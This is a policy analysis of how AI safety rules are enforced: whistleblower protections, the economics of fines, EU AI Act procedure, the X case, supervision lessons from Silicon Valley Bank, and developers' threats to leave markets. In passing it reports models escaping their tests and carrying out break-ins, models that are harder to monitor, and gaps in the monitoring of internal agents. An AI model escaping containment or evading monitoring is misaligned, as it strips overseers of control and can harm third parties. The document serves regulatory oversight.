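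Companies can also silence people through contracts. Until May 2024, OpenAI's departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on its governance team, refused to sign, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from them. SB 53 now bars developers from using contracts to prevent protected reports.

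Anthropic promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. Staff can report breaches of the safety policy anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. A report about that officer goes to at least one member of Anthropic's board. These protections are useful, but the board can change them because they are part of a voluntary policy.

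There is little evidence of how well any of this works. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired that April, says the company had warned him for sending directors a memo about poor security. OpenAI denies that it fired him for raising security concerns. Both cases came before the new laws.

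No AI developer's employee is publicly known to have used SB 53 or the EU rules to delay a release. Some may have tried without the public knowing, because both systems keep reports confidential. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly anonymised summary of employees' reports, which should at least show whether anybody is using SB 53.

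## Turning findings into changes at the developer

A developer that receives a bad finding can fix the problem, dispute the finding or do nothing. Its choice depends partly on the consequences of doing nothing, and for the largest developers most of the available penalties are small.

### What a fine costs a company with $50 billion in revenue

The economist Gary Becker set out the usual way of thinking about penalties in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A company that cares only about money will break a rule when:

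gain from breaking it > chance of detection × chance of a sanction once detected × size of the sanction

For a hypothetical developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum EU fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion. If the AI Office had a 60% chance of detecting a breach and a 50% chance of then imposing a fine, the overall chance of a fine would be 30%. If the fine were a fifth of the maximum, or $300 million, the expected cost would be $90 million, which is less than one day's revenue (about $137 million). These assumptions are guesses, because the Commission has not yet fined anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

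| Consequence | Cost to the developer | Time it takes to earn that much |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum EU fine | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
| 30% chance of a fine at a fifth of the maximum | $90 million | 16 hours |
| State penalty of $1 million | $1 million | About ten minutes |
| Six months' exclusion from a market worth a fifth of revenue | $5 billion | Five weeks |

Even a 2% chance of the exclusion would cost the developer an expected $100 million, which is more than the expected fine.

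Whether a fine deters a developer also depends on what the developer gains by breaking the law. Suppose skipping a legally required test would let it launch a model six weeks earlier, and the model would bring in $2 billion a year. Skipping the test would gain it about $230 million in revenue, so an expected fine of $90 million (a 30% chance of paying $300 million) wouldn't stop it. The fine would have to rise to about $770 million, or the chance of paying $300 million to about 77%. The Commission can set higher fines, up to the maximum, but to raise the chance of detection it needs inspectors who can find out that the developer skipped a test.

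This sum leaves out timing, legal fees, lawsuits and customers who go elsewhere. A fine due in three years worries a company less than one due next month, particularly if the managers responsible expect to have left by then. State penalties also apply per violation, so a prosecutor who could prove 200 violations would have a $200 million case. But the exclusion would reduce profit by less than $5 billion, because the developer would save the computing power it uses to serve the customers it lost.

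The calculation also counts only what the developer stands to lose. If the skipped test would have revealed a flaw that could cause billions of dollars of damage to other people, even a fine large enough to cancel the developer's gain might be much smaller than the harm. Many executives also obey the law without doing this calculation.

### From a conversation to a court ruling

An EU case usually starts with a "technical compliance dialogue", in which AI Office staff discuss with a developer how it assesses and reduces risks. The European Commission describes these dialogues as a first tool of choice, with formal powers available if they are not sufficient. Officials can ask a vague question and follow it up the same afternoon, and engineers are probably more candid than they would be in a letter that lawyers have checked.

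Developers have a reason to talk with the Commission informally. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some received no formal request in August because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice can also expect fewer requests, according to Christoph. The risk is that a developer could use good meetings to avoid written questions, which it could be fined for answering badly. Outsiders also rarely learn what changes developers agreed to make.

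If talking fails, the case can go through several more stages. The right-hand column shows how long those stages took in the Commission's case against the social network X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

| Stage | How a developer can gain time | Time taken in the X case |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Keep talking, since there is no fixed deadline | No direct equivalent |
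| Information request | Ask for an extension, or answer so narrowly that officials have to ask again | Mostly before the case opened and during it |
| Testing the model | Argue that less access would be enough | No direct equivalent |
| Preliminary findings | Ask for longer to reply, or dispute what it may see of the evidence | 7 months from opening |
| Decision and fine | Offer commitments that officials have to assess | 17 more months |
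| Remedy | Propose a weak plan and negotiate improvements | 7 months to agree, then 6 to carry out |
| Court | Appeal, and ask a judge to suspend the decision | Unresolved in September 2026 |

The Commission opened that case on 18 December 2023 and fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025. It found three breaches: misleading blue checkmarks that anyone could buy, an inadequate public record of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers who wanted data (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The decision on the checkmarks took almost two years, even though anyone online could see them.

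X then had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmarks and 90 to deal with the other two breaches. It submitted its checkmark proposals on time, according to media reports cited in Leibniz-HBI's *EU Proceedings Against X*, but a company can meet such a deadline years before it finishes making the changes.

On 16 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for the advertising record and researchers' access. A board of national regulators had judged it insufficient a month earlier, mainly because of its audit measures. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) describes how officials clarified several points for X instead of rejecting the plan. X has six months to carry it out and must then submit an independent audit. The changes are therefore due in mid-January 2027, about 37 months after the case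 began.

If the Commission opened a case against an AI developer in January 2027 and took as long, it would issue the fine in December 2028 and the changes would be due in early 2030. At one major release every 110 days, the developer would have released about ten models by then. A simple case, such as a refusal to answer questions, might go faster, but one that required testing a model could easily take longer.

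Christoph argues that the early platform cases influenced companies well before any fines, because the companies saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. This is plausible for companies that were unsure how serious the Commission was, but X committed to its improvements only after the Commission had ruled against it.

Going to court can delay the final outcome of a case by years while delaying the changes a regulator ordered much less. Google appealed against a €2.4 billion competition fine that the European Commission imposed in June 2017, and finally lost in September 2024, but it had only 90 days from the original decision to change how it displayed shopping results. How soon an AI developer has to make changes would likewise depend largely on whether a judge suspends the order during the appeal.

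Disputes about evidence can slow a case too. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would let platform and model operators see the case file only through outside advisers. This limit would protect other companies' secrets but give a developer another thing to contest.

An American developer might also have its own government's support. In September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support X's case asking the EU's General Court to annul its fine, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to draft laws protecting its citizens. The Commission now has to consider relations with Washington when it decides whether to fine another American company, even if the American arguments don't persuade the judges.

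### Five months of questions about the break-ins

The AI Office sent its first formal requests under the AI Act on 24 August. According to Mätzler, developers of the most capable models received extra questions about their additional safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in a speech that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

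The office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins after it found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Its scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to an evaluation, held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

The Commission was still asking for more information in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises its new questions about how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Officials also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

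By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had still not opened a formal case nearly five months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

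That isn't necessarily a failure, because officials have never run a case like this and opening one on weak facts would help the companies later. But the developers benefit as time passes, and they also have a serious legal argument, since the act exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. Stanciuc reports that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, although legal experts have questioned whether the act covers that. A developer can answer all of the officials' questions and still make this argument later in court.

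Three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers have urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission goes further than information requests. Uuk reports that in their open letter they ask for evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also ask for the capacity to verify what developers claim about computing power and test results, because the act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. That capacity would strengthen deterrence by raising the chance of detection, and the Commission wouldn't have to win a case first.

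### How a supervisor can get changes without a fine

Wills argues that officials can influence a company much earlier if they have regular access to its information and the freedom to choose a response. For example, officials who attend a developer's internal meetings might learn that its monitoring misses some AI agents. They could suggest a fix right away, ask for weekly progress reports if nothing happens, and delay the next launch if the company still does nothing.

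Each step costs the developer more than the last. For the $2 billion model in the earlier example, a four-week delay would cost about $150 million in revenue, more than the expected fine of $90 million, and the loss would be immediate. Supervisors may seldom have to impose the delay if the developer believes they would.

They can also oversee a cooperative company less strictly. Wills points out that companies know this may happen if they are open with information and respond to concerns. That gives a developer a reason to report problems that inspectors might never have found, while fining it for every reported problem would discourage reporting. Regular contact also makes excuses harder, because an official who has spent months with the engineering team is more likely to know whether a repair takes two days or six months.

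The EU's compliance dialogues have some of these features, since officials can follow an informal question with a formal one. But the AI Office has no general discretion to delay a launch while it waits for an answer, so the steps between a conversation and a formal measure are weaker than those Wills proposes.

There are good objections to giving officials this much freedom. They could treat two developers differently for the same fault, and a company that disagrees with an informal suggestion has no decision to appeal. Companies may not know in advance what will satisfy their supervisor. Officials could become too strict, since the public will blame them for a disaster but probably won't notice a useful model that arrived three months late. Wills adds that supervisors may gradually take on less serious matters, become friendly with the industry, or attract hackers who want the secrets they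 hold.

Wills accepts that these problems are real. The full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only where it could work, where nothing else would, and where the goal is important enough to justify the risks of discretion, and concludes that advanced AI meets this test. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe could accept the test but reject the conclusion, because they would expect the risks of discretion to outweigh the benefit of supervision.

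Some of the objections have practical answers. Supervisors could give written reasons for any request that delays a launch, and a senior official could review the request within a week. Bank supervisors also run "horizontal" examinations, in which they ask several banks the same questions at once. Doing this with AI developers would make unequal treatment easier to notice. If a developer called a problem impossible to solve, it would also show whether competitors had already solved it.

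### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Supervision can fail even when officials have the information. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could read its internal documents, question its managers and restrict its business, but the bank still collapsed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had.

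The bank had grown quickly, from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. The warnings then came in this order:

- In November 2021 supervisors issued six findings about whether the bank could raise enough cash in a crisis.
- In May 2022 they found weaknesses in its board, its risk management and its internal audit.
- In August 2022 they lowered its management rating and began preparing an agreement that would commit it to repairs.
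- In November 2022 they criticised how it measured the danger from rising interest rates.

The bank failed seven months after the supervisors began work on the agreement, before they had delivered it. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling investments. The next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion.

The bank had also failed some of its own tests of whether it could survive a sudden loss of deposits. According to the review, it responded by switching to less conservative assumptions. An AI developer could likewise make a test easier after a model fails it, and a supervisor who saw only the latest score would think the model had improved.

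The review, led by the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, concluded that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and hadn't done enough to make it fix the problems they did find. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Barr also blamed an earlier relaxation of the rules. That conclusion suited his preference for stricter rules, but the criticism of his own institution's staff was inconvenient for him.

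The collapse shows that supervisors can have the discretion to act and not use it. Every month, they could choose between an unpleasant confrontation and waiting for a little more evidence, and waiting always looked reasonable. One case can't show that supervision usually fails, because if another bank fixed a weakness after a quiet letter and survived, the public probably never heard about it.

A deadline with an automatic consequence would change how supervisors decide whether to enforce a finding. For example, if a serious finding stayed open for 60 days, the developer could be barred from releasing a more capable model unless a named official signed a waiver. Supervisors could still be lenient, but the waiver would record who made that decision. The rule would need a quick appeal process, because a mistaken finding could otherwise delay a safe model.

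### More than twice the inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment on 960 industrial plants in the same Indian state, and under the same pollution regulator, as the experiment on auditors. The regulator's officials normally decided which plants to inspect. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers added inspections that the officials couldn't direct at the plants they suspected most.

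Plants in this group received about 3.1 inspections a year, compared with 1.4 for the others. The regulator was more than twice as likely to cite them for breaking pollution standards, but no more likely to impose a costly penalty on them. They complied with the standards only slightly more often.

To explain this, the researchers built a model of how the regulator chose plants and how the plants responded. Officials had been concentrating their visits on the plants they expected to be dirtiest, which might get ten inspections a year, while half of all plants got fewer than one. Many of the extra visits therefore went to plants with moderate violations, which the regulator rarely punished. The researchers estimated that the inspections officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

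This supports Wills's case for letting officials decide where to inspect. But the estimate depends on the researchers' model and isn't a direct comparison between the two groups of plants. It also covers only discretion over whom to inspect, so it can't show whether informal advice works or whether officials will treat companies fairly.

There are only a few leading AI developers, so an inspectorate could visit all of them, but it would still have to choose which models, teams and records to examine. An AI Office with about 40 safety staff could spend the year putting every company through the same checklist, or spend half that time on the internal agents that worried its staff most. The experiment suggests that the second approach would achieve more, provided that officials have good information about where the worst problems are and are willing to penalize developers for the problems they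 find.

Issuing more findings changed little in either case. The Gujarat regulator issued extra citations, and the Federal Reserve sent a bank more and more warnings, but neither made it much more expensive to leave the problems unfixed.

### When a developer threatens to leave

Exclusion from a market is the most expensive consequence in the table of costs, but a developer can also threaten to leave the market itself. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave.

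Leaving a market altogether would rarely make sense for a developer. The hypothetical developer earns $10 billion a year in this market, a fifth of its total revenue. If $2 billion of that $10 billion is profit, the company would gain by leaving only if compliance cost more than $2 billion a year. Its competitors would also take the customers it left behind.

Withholding a single product is a more believable threat. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Meta gave away the weights of its models, so it lost little direct revenue. European companies and researchers lost the use of a free model, which gave them a reason to complain to their governments.

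A developer's threat to withhold a model is weaker when a competitor offers something similar, as OpenAI did while Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the EU. A government can therefore better resist such threats if it has several suppliers. Its own threat to ban a model is also more believable if its hospitals and ministries don't depend on one developer, because the ban would not shut them down.

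A regulator willing to keep a product off the market can get changes quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data in training, and an age check. X, by comparison, will have had more than three years to make its changes.

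The changes the Italian authority asked for required fairly little of OpenAI, though, and the company risked losing more than its Italian customers because other European authorities were considering similar action. OpenAI might have resisted longer if the Italian authority had asked it to retrain a model.

A developer's models can also still harm a country after the developer leaves its market. A company that stopped selling in Europe might avoid most of the AI Act, but an agent that escaped from its test environment in California could still break into a server in Paris. Exclusion reduces this kind of risk only if the threat of being excluded persuades the developer to improve its tests.

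### Changes that nobody ordered

Developers act on many findings without any threat. OpenAI fixed the two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in one business day. In 2026, an outside test by METR and Redwood researchers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI then extended that monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

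Both changes were in OpenAI's own interest. A flaw that lets an attacker take over a customer's computer is bad for business, and better monitoring protects the company's systems. Neither change is known to have delayed a launch. A developer is therefore most likely to act on an assessor's advice when the problem would hurt it more than the repair would, and the public most needs legal powers in other cases.

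A developer's record of accepting advice is easy to misread. Suppose it receives 20 recommendations, of which 19 cost less than $1 million each and one would delay a launch at a cost of $150 million. If it accepts only those 19, it can truthfully say that it followed 95% of the advice. A better measure is the most expensive recommendation it has accepted without being ordered to.

Someone also has to check that the changes work. X must submit an independent audit of its changes to the Commission, but an outside assessor working by agreement has no right to return unless the contract grants it. A second visit needn't take long. If a developer said its monitoring now covered every internal agent, an assessor could pick 100 agents at random from the company's computing records and look for each one in the monitoring logs. Ten missing agents would suggest that the monitoring still missed about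 a tenth of all internal agents.
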